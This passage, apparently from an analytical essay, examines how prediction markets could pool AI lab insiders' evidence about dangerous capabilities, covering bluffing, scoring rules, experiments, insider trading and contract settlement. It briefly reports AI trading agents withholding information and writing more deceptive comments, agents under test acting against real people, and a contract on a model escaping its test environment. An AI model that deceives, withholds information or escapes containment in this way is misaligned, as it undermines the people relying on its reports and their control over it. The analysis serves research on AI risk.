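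Alice expects to earn $2,877 this way, compared with $2,158 for honest trading when Bob trusts her. She could earn $3,466 by waiting until Bob has traded, but the example does not allow this. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues also proved that if Alice can set any price, the opening trade that leaves Bob the least profit moves the price to the probability that anyone who knows her strategy should assign. Kong and Schoenebeck cite a study of another restricted setting in which traders could misreport but never did in equilibrium.

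For traders with no outside incentive, silence therefore seems a bigger problem than lying. But real traders may not know each other's strategies, and an outside regulator certainly wouldn't. Rahul Sami, who studied bluffing with Stanko Dimitrov, thought that profitable bluffs "could happen quite widely", according to The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*.

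### Discounting later trades

Dimitrov and Sami's remedy was to make later trades more expensive. The version that Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues analyse shrinks the stakes each round by multiplying all gains and losses by a further factor δ, less than one. In the three-trade game, the capability insider would rather reveal at once than wait if the stakes for the last trade are below 62 per cent of those for the first (2,158 / 3,466). In the 60–40 version of the running example, the last trade's stakes would have to be below 3 per cent of the first's.

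The same percentages apply to the ordinary risk that someone else will reveal an insider's information first. If a finding has a 50 per cent chance of leaking before the last trade, the capability insider should trade now, but the deployment insider should still wait.

Without discounting, an open-ended market with independent signals has no equilibrium that reveals everything in a finite number of trades, provided that each signal always adds something to the others. With discounting, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues proved that the missing information shrinks exponentially. Their bound depends on a coefficient *C*, which is the sum of what the two signals are worth separately, divided by what they are worth together. After *k* rounds, in each of which both traders trade once, the share of the information still missing is at most

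(1 − *C*) / (1 − δᵏ).

*C* is 0.77 for the capability and safeguards contract and 0.06 for the 60–40 example. If the stakes halve every round, the bound after five rounds is 24 per cent for the contract and 97 per cent for the example. Real traders might do much better than these upper limits, but the bound guarantees almost nothing where the delay is worst. For exact parity, *C* is zero and there is no guarantee.

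Discounting also underpays people for evidence that did not exist earlier, such as the results of a test that finishes in the ninth month. The organiser could restore full stakes after each major evaluation, but insiders who expected this would wait until then to trade.

### Changing the scoring rule

The choice of scoring rule can turn substitutes into complements. In the example with two separate tests, the logarithmic rule gave Alice a reason to go first. Under the Brier rule, with the same $10,000 stakes, she would earn $152 by going first and $190 by waiting. One positive test raises the chance of the capability from 10 to 31 per cent, and a second raises it to 64 per cent. Much of the movement that the Brier rule rewards therefore comes only with the second test. Chen and Waggoner use an example with the same numbers to show that such signals may not be substitutes under the Brier rule.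 They also prove that signals which are independent given the outcome are always strong substitutes under the logarithmic rule, which is another reason to prefer that rule for rare dangers.

More generally, Chen and Waggoner suggest a rule that pays most for information that moves the forecast when it is near its starting point, and less when it is further away. Anunrojwong (2018), in *Structure and Design of Informational Substitutes*, shows that finding a rule that makes given signals substitutes is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But the program requires the joint probabilities of the signals and the outcome, which an outside organiser would rarely have.

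Chen and Waggoner showed that two independent yes-or-no facts are complements under every scoring rule if each has a probability between 25 and 75 per cent and the outcome depends on their parity, meaning whether an odd or even number of them are true. No choice of scoring rule will then get insiders to reveal them early. Anunrojwong proved that when yes-or-no signals together determine the outcome, parity and its opposite are the only patterns that make the signals complements under every scoring rule.

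### Paying for each piece

The organiser can instead change what the market forecasts. Adding a separate contract on which version the company deploys, which earlier made the incident market separable, does not make Alice trade early. In the 60–40 example, she earns $6,730 on the deployment contract whenever she trades it, because nobody else knows the answer. The incident contract adds only $193 if she trades early but another $6,730 if she waits for Bob, for a total of $13,460.

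A single combinatorial market over all four states works better, provided it uses the logarithmic rule. In that market, a bet on the deployed version also changes the odds of an incident, so Alice can't profit from the same fact twice. She earns $6,730 whether she trades first or last, so if she discounts later earnings even slightly, she will prefer to trade early. If the safeguards fit the deployed version 70 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, she earns $6,931 by trading first and $6,109 by waiting.

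This follows from Chen and Waggoner's result that, under the logarithmic rule, signals are substitutes if they are independent given the state. Knowing the full state fixes every signal, so the signals meet that condition. The method therefore works even for parity, where changing the scoring rule cannot work. It costs the organiser more, an expected $13,460 in the 60–40 example compared with $6,923 for the incident contract alone. The organiser must also be able to include and settle every fact the insiders hold.

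### Closing early

The organiser can close the market earlier if insiders will wait until the end, but if Alice and Bob both save their trades for the final minute, neither has time to use what the other reveals. An organiser who knows the participants could avoid this by giving each of them a single turn at a set time. They would then report honestly, because they would have no later trade to save information for. Whoever goes last in the 60–40 example still earns 35 times as much as the other, so drawing the order by lot would be fairer.

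Closing a market early also excludes later evidence, so a series of short markets is attractive. Each market needs its own event, such as an incident in that month. If they all pay out on the same distant event, an insider can treat them as one long market and wait until the last one to trade.

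## How much private information prices have absorbed

The theorems describe traders who calculate perfectly and know what kind of evidence everyone else has. Real traders do neither, so how much of their private information reaches the price has to be measured. Researchers have studied this in laboratories, where they hand out the information themselves; inside companies, where employees bet on sales and deadlines; and on public platforms, where some traders seem to have bet using military secrets.

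### Laboratory markets

In *Security Design and Information Aggregation in Markets*, Chen and Kwasnica tested whether the choice of security affects how well prices absorb private information. They gave out all the information themselves, so they knew what the price should be. Each student in a group of five received a clue, G or B, with equal probability and independently of the others. In five sessions, the security paid 150 experimental dollars if most of the clues were G and 50 if most were B. In six other sessions, it paid 150 if the number of G clues was odd and 50 if it was even, which is the parity problem again. Each session had eight markets of up to ten rounds. In every round the students submitted bids, and the average bid became the price.

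According to Feigenbaum and colleagues' model, the majority price should equal the correct payoff from the second round on, and the parity price should stay at 100. The majority markets did better than the parity markets but fell far short of the model's prediction. Their final price came within 25 of the correct payoff in 17 of 40 markets, compared with 5 of 48 parity markets. The price finished closer to the wrong payoff than to the right one in 14 of the majority markets and in exactly half of the parity markets, as it would if the students had been guessing.

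The students probably struggled partly because they had to read small price differences. A student with a G clue should value the majority security at 118.75, and a student with a B clue at 81.25. Each extra G clue raises the first average price by only 7.50, and everyone has to work out the number of G clues from that average. One student who bids 37.50 too low hides a clue completely. Only 13 of the 200 first-round bids in the majority markets were close to the bidder's correct valuation, and the students tended to bid too low. The stakes were also small, since the difference between the two payoffs was worth only $1.25. Lab staff with more money at stake might bid more carefully, but in the nearly balanced incident market described earlier, they would have to notice a difference of one cent in a dollar.

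An older experiment supports offering more securities. Plott and Sunder (1988) ran markets with three possible states and told each trader one state that had not occurred, so that the traders together knew the true one. The markets pooled this information in some environments but not in others, and Galanis gives a complete set of claims as an example of where they succeeded. Chen and Kwasnica, reviewing earlier work, note that a single security also worked if it was worth the same to every trader. They add that when its value differed between traders, later experiments by Forsythe and Lundholm succeeded only with experienced traders. AI company staff may resemble this harder case, because employees with large shareholdings and employees with none have different interests in whether an incident happens.

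*Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Shachat and Srinivasan, 2022) reports laboratory markets in which prices had no correlation with the asset's true value. The prices were not very volatile and settled at levels that traders had come to treat as normal, so an organiser might easily mistake them for an informed consensus.

*How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?* (Page and Siemroth, 2021) gives the best overall estimate. Page and Siemroth developed a way to measure how much of the traders' information prices reflected and applied it to 664 experimental markets from five studies. Prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information.

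In the earlier example of two employees with independent evidence of danger, the price should rise from 10 to about 62 cents. If it absorbed only half of this evidence, it would rise to 30 cents. The organiser could not correct for this by doubling every price movement, because an average over hundreds of markets doesn't show how much information is missing from any one market's price.

Prediction markets' good record on other topics may not carry over to unreleased AI models. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve Board study which found that markets on Kalshi, an American exchange, forecast inflation and economic growth about as well as professionals do, or better. Most of the evidence on those questions is public. An organiser who wants to know about an unreleased model needs private information, which markets absorb least well.

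### AI traders

In Galanis's experiment with AI traders, described earlier, the median market did well in the easier designs but no better than guessing in the hardest. Some markets failed so badly that the average squared error across all 1,772 markets in the first round of tests was 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time.

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with three frontier models. The table shows how often the final price came within 10 cents of the truth. It compares these models with the four most capable of the twelve teams from January.

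| The security pays if | Each agent knows | What is true | Best January teams | April models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three facts are true | One fact | All three | 66% | 81% |
| All three facts are true | One fact | Two of the three | 87% | 100% |
| All three facts are true | One fact | All three | 44% | 51% |
| Exactly two facts are true | Two facts | All three | 22% | 17% |

In the hardest design, greater ability mostly made the agents more cautious. Across all twelve January teams, 30 per cent of these markets ended more than 90 cents from the true value, compared with 10 per cent for the April models. Two-thirds of the April markets finished close to 50 cents, which is better than a confident mistake but gives the organiser no information.

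In the design where all three facts must be true, the April models, like the earlier ones, did worse when the security paid. One likely reason is that an agent who knows that a fact is false can settle the price alone.

Galanis also found that trading for nine rounds instead of three made no detectable difference, and neither did letting the agents post public comments. The agents wrote an average of 40 words in these comments, compared with 84 in their private notes, and often held back what they knew. Telling a new set of agents what had happened in the first 1,772 markets didn't improve their prices, but it made their comments more deceptive.

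Human staff would lack some of the help these agents had. Every agent's prompt included exactly what kind of information the others had, a list of past trades and how far each possible trade would move the price. On the other hand, the April models are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may reason better about one another.

### Company markets

A few dozen traders can be enough for a useful internal prediction market, and an AI lab could support a market of about that size. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, which Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland wrote in 2021 for Upstart, a lending company considering its own market, reviews the record of such markets. At Hewlett-Packard, a market forecast printer sales more accurately than the company's usual process. At Siemens, a market predicted that the company would definitely miss a software deadline that the official planning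 tools suggested it could still meet. These markets had only 20 to 60 traders, and the companies gave them starting portfolios or matched their deposits.

The Siemens market is the closest precedent for what a safety organiser wants, because the employees knew something unwelcome that official reports did not show. But their evidence probably overlapped a good deal, since most people on a late project can see that it is late. Sales forecasts are also a favourable case, because if each salesperson knows about one region, a security on total sales is close to additive, and additive securities cannot produce a false consensus. Neither example tests whether a market can combine facts that are useful only together, such as which model version a company will deploy and which version its safeguards fit.

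*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), the largest study of company markets, covers Google, Ford and a third firm. Few people traded, the rewards were small, outsiders could not join, and some traders may have been biased or had ulterior motives. The markets still improved on expert forecasts at all three companies, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25 per cent. A reduction of that size makes the typical error about 13 per cent smaller, which is a useful but modest gain.

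An earlier paper, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that prices in Google's prediction markets were too optimistic. New employees took the optimistic side of trades, and the bias was larger on days when Google's share price was rising. A one-day rise in the share price is weak evidence about most internal projects, so employees' mood was probably affecting their bets. Staff at an AI company with many recent hires and a fast-rising valuation might well have the same bias and underestimate the chance of an incident.

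Cowgill and colleagues also found that people who sat within a few feet of each other tended to make similar trades. This suggests that information, or at least opinion, spreads between neighbouring desks before it reaches the market. Forty traders in four teams may therefore provide far fewer than forty independent opinions. The finding also means that a market is most useful for connecting people who don't sit together, who are also the least able to guess what each other's trades mean.

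### Why companies gave up on them

Yagudin and colleagues list 27 organisations that have tried prediction markets, including Microsoft, Intel and Goldman Sachs. Most used them only briefly. Hewlett-Packard seems to have stopped when its collaboration with Caltech academics ended, and Google's first market closed after its main supporters left.

Google started a second market, Gleangen, in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that it attracted more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees, who played for imaginary money and a place on a leaderboard. Any employee could propose a question, but most wrote them so badly that moderators had to correct them. The most popular use was guessing when employees would have to return to the office. The Google staff who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no evidence that executives paid much attention to the results.

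Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, said the first market had avoided more important subjects because of securities law. The company most wanted probabilities for events such as acquisitions, which only a small group knew about, but anyone who saw the price of such a contract would learn part of the secret and legally become an insider. The company therefore needed questions that were interesting but not financially sensitive, and those were hard to find.

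Varian's problem would be worse at an AI lab. If a contract on a dangerous capability attracted informed trading, its price would be among the company's most sensitive information, and managers would want to restrict the question to a few people. The good results from Google and Ford are weak evidence about such questions, because they come from questions that managers were willing to let many employees see.

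Yagudin and colleagues are more confident that companies abandon these markets than about why. The reasons they think most likely are clumsy software, the effort of writing questions that are both clear and useful, and the social cost of exposing colleagues' excuses. They also think managers may not notice an improvement of, say, 20 per cent in the quality of decisions. They advised Upstart against setting up an internal market, except perhaps for limited purposes. They suspect that the academic literature is too favourable, because researchers who lose interest in prediction markets seldom publish their reasons.

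An outside organiser, such as a regulator, would avoid some of these difficulties. It would not have to protect a manager's reputation, and it could commit in advance to act on certain prices, which would solve the problem of executives ignoring them. But the questions would be no easier to write, and a regulator would have more trouble telling which ones the staff could answer.

### Finding insiders on public platforms

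People sometimes trade on real secrets in public prediction markets, but rarely in company ones. The largest source of suspected cases is Polymarket, which records trades on a public blockchain under pseudonyms. Researchers can see which accounts bought what and when, but they have to infer what the traders knew.

Mitts and Ofir did this by scoring each pair of account and market. The score combines five signals: whether the bet was large compared with other people's, large for that trader, profitable, and placed shortly before the event, and whether the trader bet consistently in one direction. They screened over 93,000 markets from February 2024 to February 2026 and flagged 210,718 pairs, which won 69.9 per cent of the time and made about $143 million in unusual profits.

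Profit is one of the five signals used to flag bets, so the high win rate among flagged bets is partly a result of the selection. Mitts and Ofir found that the rate was more than 60 standard deviations above what a simulation of chance produced, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out coincidence or see whether a bet was part of a larger strategy. They consider $143 million almost certainly a lower bound, since the screen misses small bets and traders who take care to avoid detection. But the true figure could be lower, because some of the flagged traders may simply have been skilled or lucky. The average profit was about $680 per pair, so most of these bets made far less than the ones reported in newspapers.

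Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung instead looked for skill in the trading history of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025. Nechepurenko (2026) explains their method in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*. For each account, they kept the events, sizes, prices and times of the bets but randomly switched bets between buying and selling. They repeated this 10,000 times and called an account a skilled winner if its real profit beat the profit in at least 95 per cent of the random versions.

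About 3 per cent of accounts passed. The Jerusalem Post reported that their trades predicted both the next price movement and the final outcome, and that these accounts tended to be the first to react to new information. Some accounts will pass a 5 per cent threshold by luck, so repeated success is better evidence of skill. When the researchers divided the events at random into two groups, 44 per cent of the accounts that passed on one group also passed on the other. The comparable figure for managers of equity funds is about 10 per cent.

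This test shows that a small minority makes prices accurate, but it can't show that the minority has secret information. As Nechepurenko points out, someone who is good at pricing basketball bets looks the same as someone who trades on classified intelligence. The test also excludes the typical insider, because it covers only accounts that traded on at least ten events. Gómez-Cram and colleagues therefore used a separate rule for new accounts that bet heavily on one event and then stopped trading. It flagged 1,950 accounts, but nobody knows how many belong to insiders.

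The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* examines large bets on unlikely outcomes, defined as bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. If prices were right, at most about 35 per cent of these bets should win. On military and defence markets, more than half did. This measure is simpler than a composite score, and the result is harder to explain away because the research group chose the bets by price and size, not by whether they won.

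### How far prices moved before the news

A large insider profit suggests that the price had not yet absorbed the insider's information. In the hours before the American and Israeli strike on Iran on February 28, 2026, six new Polymarket accounts bought contracts that paid if a strike happened by that day. They paid as little as 10 cents a contract and together made about $1.2 million. One of them first traded 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied only a 17 per cent chance of a strike. Another account made about $485,000 from $38,500 on contracts about the capture of Venezuela's president, which implies an average price of 7 or 8 cents. It made its largest trades only hours before the announcement.

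These trades came surprisingly late, given that someone who knows a decisive fact has reason to trade on it quickly. The traders may have learned of the operations late, or they may have waited because plans could change or early bets might attract attention. Anyone watching these prices would have had very little warning.

Nechepurenko has tried to measure how much of a price movement comes before the news. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) defines an information leakage score for a single market:

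leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price).

If a contract opens at 20 cents, stands at 60 cents just before the news and then pays $1, the score is 0.4 / 0.8, or 50 per cent. A score near zero means the news surprised traders.

The score was very hard to calculate. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) started with 12,708 markets on military, corporate and regulatory events, where insiders could plausibly have traded. Only 88 gave a usable score, and only 12 of those scores were robust to small changes in the assumed time of the news. Of 32 markets linked to publicly documented cases of suspected insider trading, the only one with a usable score was on the American securities regulator's approval of a Bitcoin fund. About 1 per cent of that market's eventual price move came before the news. An earlier calculation for one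 Iran contract gave 11 per cent, but dating the event differently changed the result to minus 33 per cent.

The typical score among the 88 markets was negative, which means that prices had moved away from the eventual outcome. Much of this arose because a contract's correct price can fall simply because time passes without the event. For example, a contract that pays $1 if an incident happens within a year might open at 30 cents. If the risk is constant and nothing happens for six months, the correct price falls to about 16 cents. An incident the next day would then give a score of minus 20 per cent, although every price was reasonable. When Nechepurenko corrected for this effect, the typical score for formal regulatory decisions after 2024 rose to almost zero, but the score for regulatory announcements remained clearly negative.

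This evidence is thin, and nobody knows how many of the 88 markets insiders traded in. But it does not support the hope that prices on secret decisions usually move towards the truth well before the public finds out.

A single insider's bet can have a larger effect if other traders copy it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that professional traders and automated accounts appear to copy the bets of likely insiders. This is a practical version of the step in the theorems where traders infer what somebody else must know, although the copiers seem to rely on the trader's profile as well as the price. The Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* describes that profile as an account that bets on few markets and few topics and wins more than 75 per cent of its large bets on unlikely outcomes. A market that hid its traders' histories would protect insiders but would also make them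 harder to copy.

### From a million accounts to a few dozen staff

An AI lab could not reproduce the conditions that make public platforms accurate. If 3 per cent of traders account for most of that accuracy, a market of 40 employees would contain about one such trader. Public platforms also let bad traders leave and good ones grow rich, while a company is limited to the people it employs. The lab's staff would have better information, but many, like the students in Chen and Kwasnica's experiment, would not know how to trade on it.

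Public platforms also have many losing traders who in effect pay the informed ones. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that market makers earned twice as much per contract in "single-name" markets as in broad ones, even though informed trades moved prices more there. Bartlett argues that ordinary traders bet too often on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no", and that their losses cover what market makers lose to insiders. A closed market for lab staff would lack these traders, so the organiser's subsidy would have to replace their money. On an open platform, the habit of betting on "yes" could make a contract on an AI incident too expensive, and the organiser might mistake the high price for a warning.

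The suspected insiders on Polymarket also had far more to gain than lab staff would. Several made hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the subsidised markets in the earlier examples pay a few thousand at most for a decisive fact, so the Polymarket cases don't show that an engineer would risk a well-paid job for that amount.

This record includes bets on AI companies. Mitts and Ofir mention a trader who seemed to know in advance about the launch of OpenAI's browser, and another who made over $1 million by predicting Google's list of the year's top searches. So people with inside knowledge of technology companies are probably willing to bet on it, at least when the subject is a product or a publication. In each case, though, one person could know the whole answer, so nobody had to combine two harmless-looking facts from different teams. The same was true of the Iran strike and Taylor Swift's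 engagement, which also attracted suspicious bets.

When evidence is split in this way, the laboratory experiments are the better guide, even though the traders were students playing for small sums. An organiser could improve on them cheaply by running the same kind of experiment with the lab's own staff, giving each participant an artificial clue, opening a market in a security with the same structure as the planned contract, and comparing the final price with the known answer. If the staff can't pool a few artificial clues, the organiser should not expect them to pool real ones.

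## Choosing contracts that can be settled

In a laboratory market, the researcher knows the right answer and pays everyone at the end of the session. The theorems similarly assume that the true state eventually becomes known and the organiser can pay each trader accordingly. Contracts on AI catastrophes fit this assumption poorly because such events are rare, may take years to happen, and could leave nobody able to collect.

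Prices for rare events are hard to check. Suppose traders put the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 per cent. The chance of a decade without one is 90 per cent if they are right and 74 per cent if the true risk is 3 per cent, so such a decade would be only weak evidence that the right price was 1 per cent rather than 3.

A long wait for settlement distorts a contract's price. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a trader who thinks a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents. She expects to make 10 cents whether the contract pays tomorrow or in five years, but over five years she could earn more from a bond. For unlikely events, the wait tends to keep prices too high, because few people will tie up nearly a dollar to earn a few cents by betting against them. If bonds pay 4 per cent a year, a five-year contract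 on an incident could stay at 17 cents even if every trader knew the incident was impossible.

Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions. Because the change is recent, Maresca had too few long contracts to study and simulated markets with AI traders instead. Lengthening a contract from four days to two years made prices less accurate, and paying interest removed about 83 per cent of that loss. Interest also raised the share of their wealth that traders put into the market from 17 to 62 per cent. Without interest, the longer contract moved prices only 0.7 percentage points toward 50 cents, compared with 5 to 11 points in Page and Clemen's earlier study of real markets. An organiser should probably pay interest. Even a bias of 0.7 points matters for a contract that should cost one cent.

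Interest does not help with a contract on human extinction, because nobody who bought it could ever collect. Even a trader who was certain of extinction would pay nothing for it. The bet makes sense only if the optimist pays now and the pessimist repays with interest if humanity survives, which makes it a loan. A pessimist who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years could borrow at 5.1 per cent a year instead of 4 and expect to repay the same amount on average. But a lender might charge the higher rate because some borrowers default, so the organiser could not infer the risk of extinction from the interest rate.

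### What a proxy leaves open

Organisers therefore turn to proxies, which pay on an outcome that can be observed soon, such as whether a model passes a test of hacking skill. Suppose "the model passes" trades at 60 cents, and there is no risk of an incident unless it passes. If insiders think a pass carries a 5 per cent chance of an incident, the overall risk is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3 per cent. If they think it carries a 50 per cent chance, the overall risk is 30 per cent. The test contract trades at 60 cents in both cases, so even a correct price does not distinguish a 3 per cent risk from a 30 per cent one.

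A second contract that pays $1 if the model passes and an incident follows would show how likely an incident is after a pass. It should trade at 3 cents if that chance is 5 per cent and at 30 cents if it is 50 per cent. Dividing its price by 60 cents, the price of the contract on passing, recovers the chance. But this contract is again slow to settle and usually pays nothing. It is also sensitive to small pricing errors. If it trades at 6 cents when it should trade at 3, the implied chance of an incident after a pass doubles to 10 per cent.

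The organiser could instead ask outside experts how likely an incident is after a pass. The likelihood depends partly on attackers, whom a security agency may understand better than lab staff do, but also on the model's safeguards, which insiders understand best.

In 2026, harm from AI did not rise in step with its capabilities. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses,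 largely with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Contracts on the strongest models' test scores would have been a poor guide to the timing or source of these attacks.

The answer also depends on which test the contract names. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the consultancy noze, the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of those labelled "Elite". A contract on a perfect ExploitBench score would have paid in full, while one on solving an Elite challenge in Irregular's evaluation would have paid nothing.

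### Who decides whether a contract pays

The appendix to *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* sets four tests for a workable contract:

- **Verifiability.** Anyone can check the outcome objectively.
- **Stability.** Somebody will keep publishing the same data, measured in the same way, until the contract ends.
- **Robustness to gaming.** No trader can cheaply change the outcome.
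- **Attention.** Enough people care about the question to trade on it.

The essay is mainly about economic contracts, and official employment statistics easily pass the first three tests. Contracts on AI risk do worse. A contract on whether AI "caused" some harm fails the first test, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. Attention matters less if the organiser funds a market maker, since a market scoring rule works with only a few traders.

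Published evaluations are the most obvious way to settle a contract. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, released results from its hardest cyber test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Suppose a contract had paid $1 if GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in at least half of its runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive as writing, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The people who built the test might therefore have priced the contract too low, and OpenAI staff who had seen the model at work could have corrected the price.

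According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an infrastructure fault stopped the last of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs, so the rules of such a contract must specify whether an aborted run counts as a failure. A setup error also gave the models extra starting access, and someone who had bet on "no" could cite this to dispute the result. Constantin notes that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. For the next 18 days, anyone who had seen the result could have traded on it without knowing anything else about the model. The organiser should close trading when the test begins, so that the rewards go to people who can predict the result.

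AISI controls settlement here because it decides what to test and publish, although it needs a lab to supply the unreleased model. Its testing can also be delayed. In August it reported that AI agents under test had acted against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its testing only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A contract due in September might have had no result to settle on. The Zero Energy contract would also have left out what staff know about safeguards, because AISI switched the safeguards off for the test. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public use.

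A lab's own risk rating can come earlier and draw on more evidence. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, OpenAI announced on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The rating means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. AISI's results supported the rating three months later. But the lab completely controls this outcome and could change its rating scheme or stop publishing ratings. The essay on AI markets gives dependence on one company's voluntary disclosure as an example of instability.

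The price of a contract on the rating also depends on what traders expect managers to announce, which may differ from what staff believe. An engineer who thinks a model deserves the "Critical" rating, but expects managers to withhold it, has an incentive to bet against that rating. The bet would lower the price and hide a disagreement that the organiser wants to know about.

An auditor can settle contracts on facts that a lab never publishes, such as whether an internal test succeeded before a certain date. The auditor doesn't have to check every contract. An organiser could open twenty, randomly pick two at the end for the auditor to settle, and refund the trades on the rest. If the stakes were multiplied by ten, risk-neutral traders would have the same expected reward as if all twenty were settled. The auditor has to work from the lab's records, so these contracts can't cover anything that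 nobody wrote down. Managers who know which contracts are open might also discourage staff from recording relevant facts.

### Letting later traders settle the contract

Another design does without an observed outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, score each trader against the market's own final forecast. Traders arrive one at a time and make one forecast each. After every forecast, the market closes with some small fixed probability. The last trader has seen all the earlier forecasts, so the last forecast can stand in for the truth. If it is *r*, a trader who moved the forecast from *q* to *y* earns

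*r* ln(*y* / *q*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *y*) / (1 − *q*)),

which is what the logarithmic rule would pay on average if *r* were the true probability. The last few traders receive a flat fee, because too few people come after them to score them fairly.

In the earlier example, one employee's evidence raises the chance of an incident from 10 to 30 per cent. If later evidence takes the final forecast to 62 per cent, the employee earns $5,856 as soon as the market closes, at $10,000 per unit of score. An ordinary market would pay the employee $10,986 after an incident, or charge them $2,513 once the deadline passed without one.

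Scoring traders against each other can tempt them to exaggerate, in the hope that the others will follow and become too certain. Srinivasan and colleagues show that the effect of one false report fades as more people add independent evidence. If each trader has a yes-or-no test that is right 80 per cent of the time, their formula implies that honesty is the best strategy for anyone with at least six such traders still to come, provided the others are honest. To score ten traders on average, the organiser would set the closing probability at 1/16 and expect about sixteen traders in all.

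Few labs would have sixteen independent sources of evidence on one question. The proof also requires a common prior and signals that are independent given the outcome, so it does not cover complementary facts like those the deployment and safeguards insiders hold.

The last traders control settlement, and their flat fee gives them no reason to think hard. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest making trusted people the last traders if the organiser has enough of them. They also call for experiments on their design. Some earlier self-resolving markets have done fairly well, according to the review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024). In one experiment they predicted the share of black balls as accurately as an ordinary market, though participants may not have understood how the two differed. In another they did slightly worse.

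In principle, a self-resolving market on the chance of human extinction this century could pay out next month. But only other traders' opinions would correct the price, and Srinivasan and colleagues caution that the probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to elicit.

The table compares these options with conditional contracts, which pay only if somebody takes a particular decision and otherwise refund the traders.

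| Basis for settlement | Who controls it | Insider evidence it leaves out | Weakest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evaluation | The evaluator, and the lab that supplies the model | Safeguards, release plans and anything the test does not cover | Stability |
| Lab's own risk rating | The lab's managers | Disagreement with the managers | Stability |
| Audited fact | The auditor, using the lab's records | Anything nobody wrote down | Attention |
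| Incident, conditional on a decision | The decision maker, then whoever investigates the incident | Evidence about options that the decision maker never chooses | Verifiability |
| Later traders' forecast | The last traders | Facts that are useful only in combination | Verifiability |

### A menu for cyberattack capability

Each option leaves something out, so an organiser would want to combine several. Suppose a lab plans to release a model, M, by the end of June 2027. The organiser wants to know whether M will lead to a serious cyberattack and offers six contracts.

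| Contract | It pays $1 if | Who settles it | Insider who could trade on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | M, with safeguards off, breaks into a named test network in at least half of its completed runs | A government evaluator | Someone who runs the lab's own hacking tests |
| Safeguards | Outside testers get M, with safeguards on, to carry out a listed attack within 200 hours | The outside testers | A safeguards engineer |
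| Containment | M reached a system outside its test environment before release | An auditor | A security engineer |
| Release | The public can use M by 30 June 2027 | Anyone can check | A release manager |
| Incident | M probably carried out an attack that cost at least $100 million by June 2028 | An expert panel | An analyst who monitors misuse |
| Release and incident | The release and incident contracts both pay | Follows from the other two | An analyst who knows how customers misuse the lab's models |

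Someone who has watched M break into a similar network can buy the capability contract, and an engineer who knows a way around the safeguards can buy the second contract, without either needing to know what the other knows. When both prices have risen, any trader can infer that M is capable and poorly guarded, and buy the incident contract.

The safeguards contract relies on outside testers because the lab's own figures are easy to misread. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber "jailbreak" tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI chose those tests, and a determined attacker may need only one method that works.

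The last two contracts help to show where the danger comes from. If "incident" trades at 4 cents and "release and incident" at 2.4, traders put the chance of an incident without a timely release at 1.6 per cent. A security engineer who knows that outsiders could steal M can buy "incident", which pays out even if the lab never releases M.

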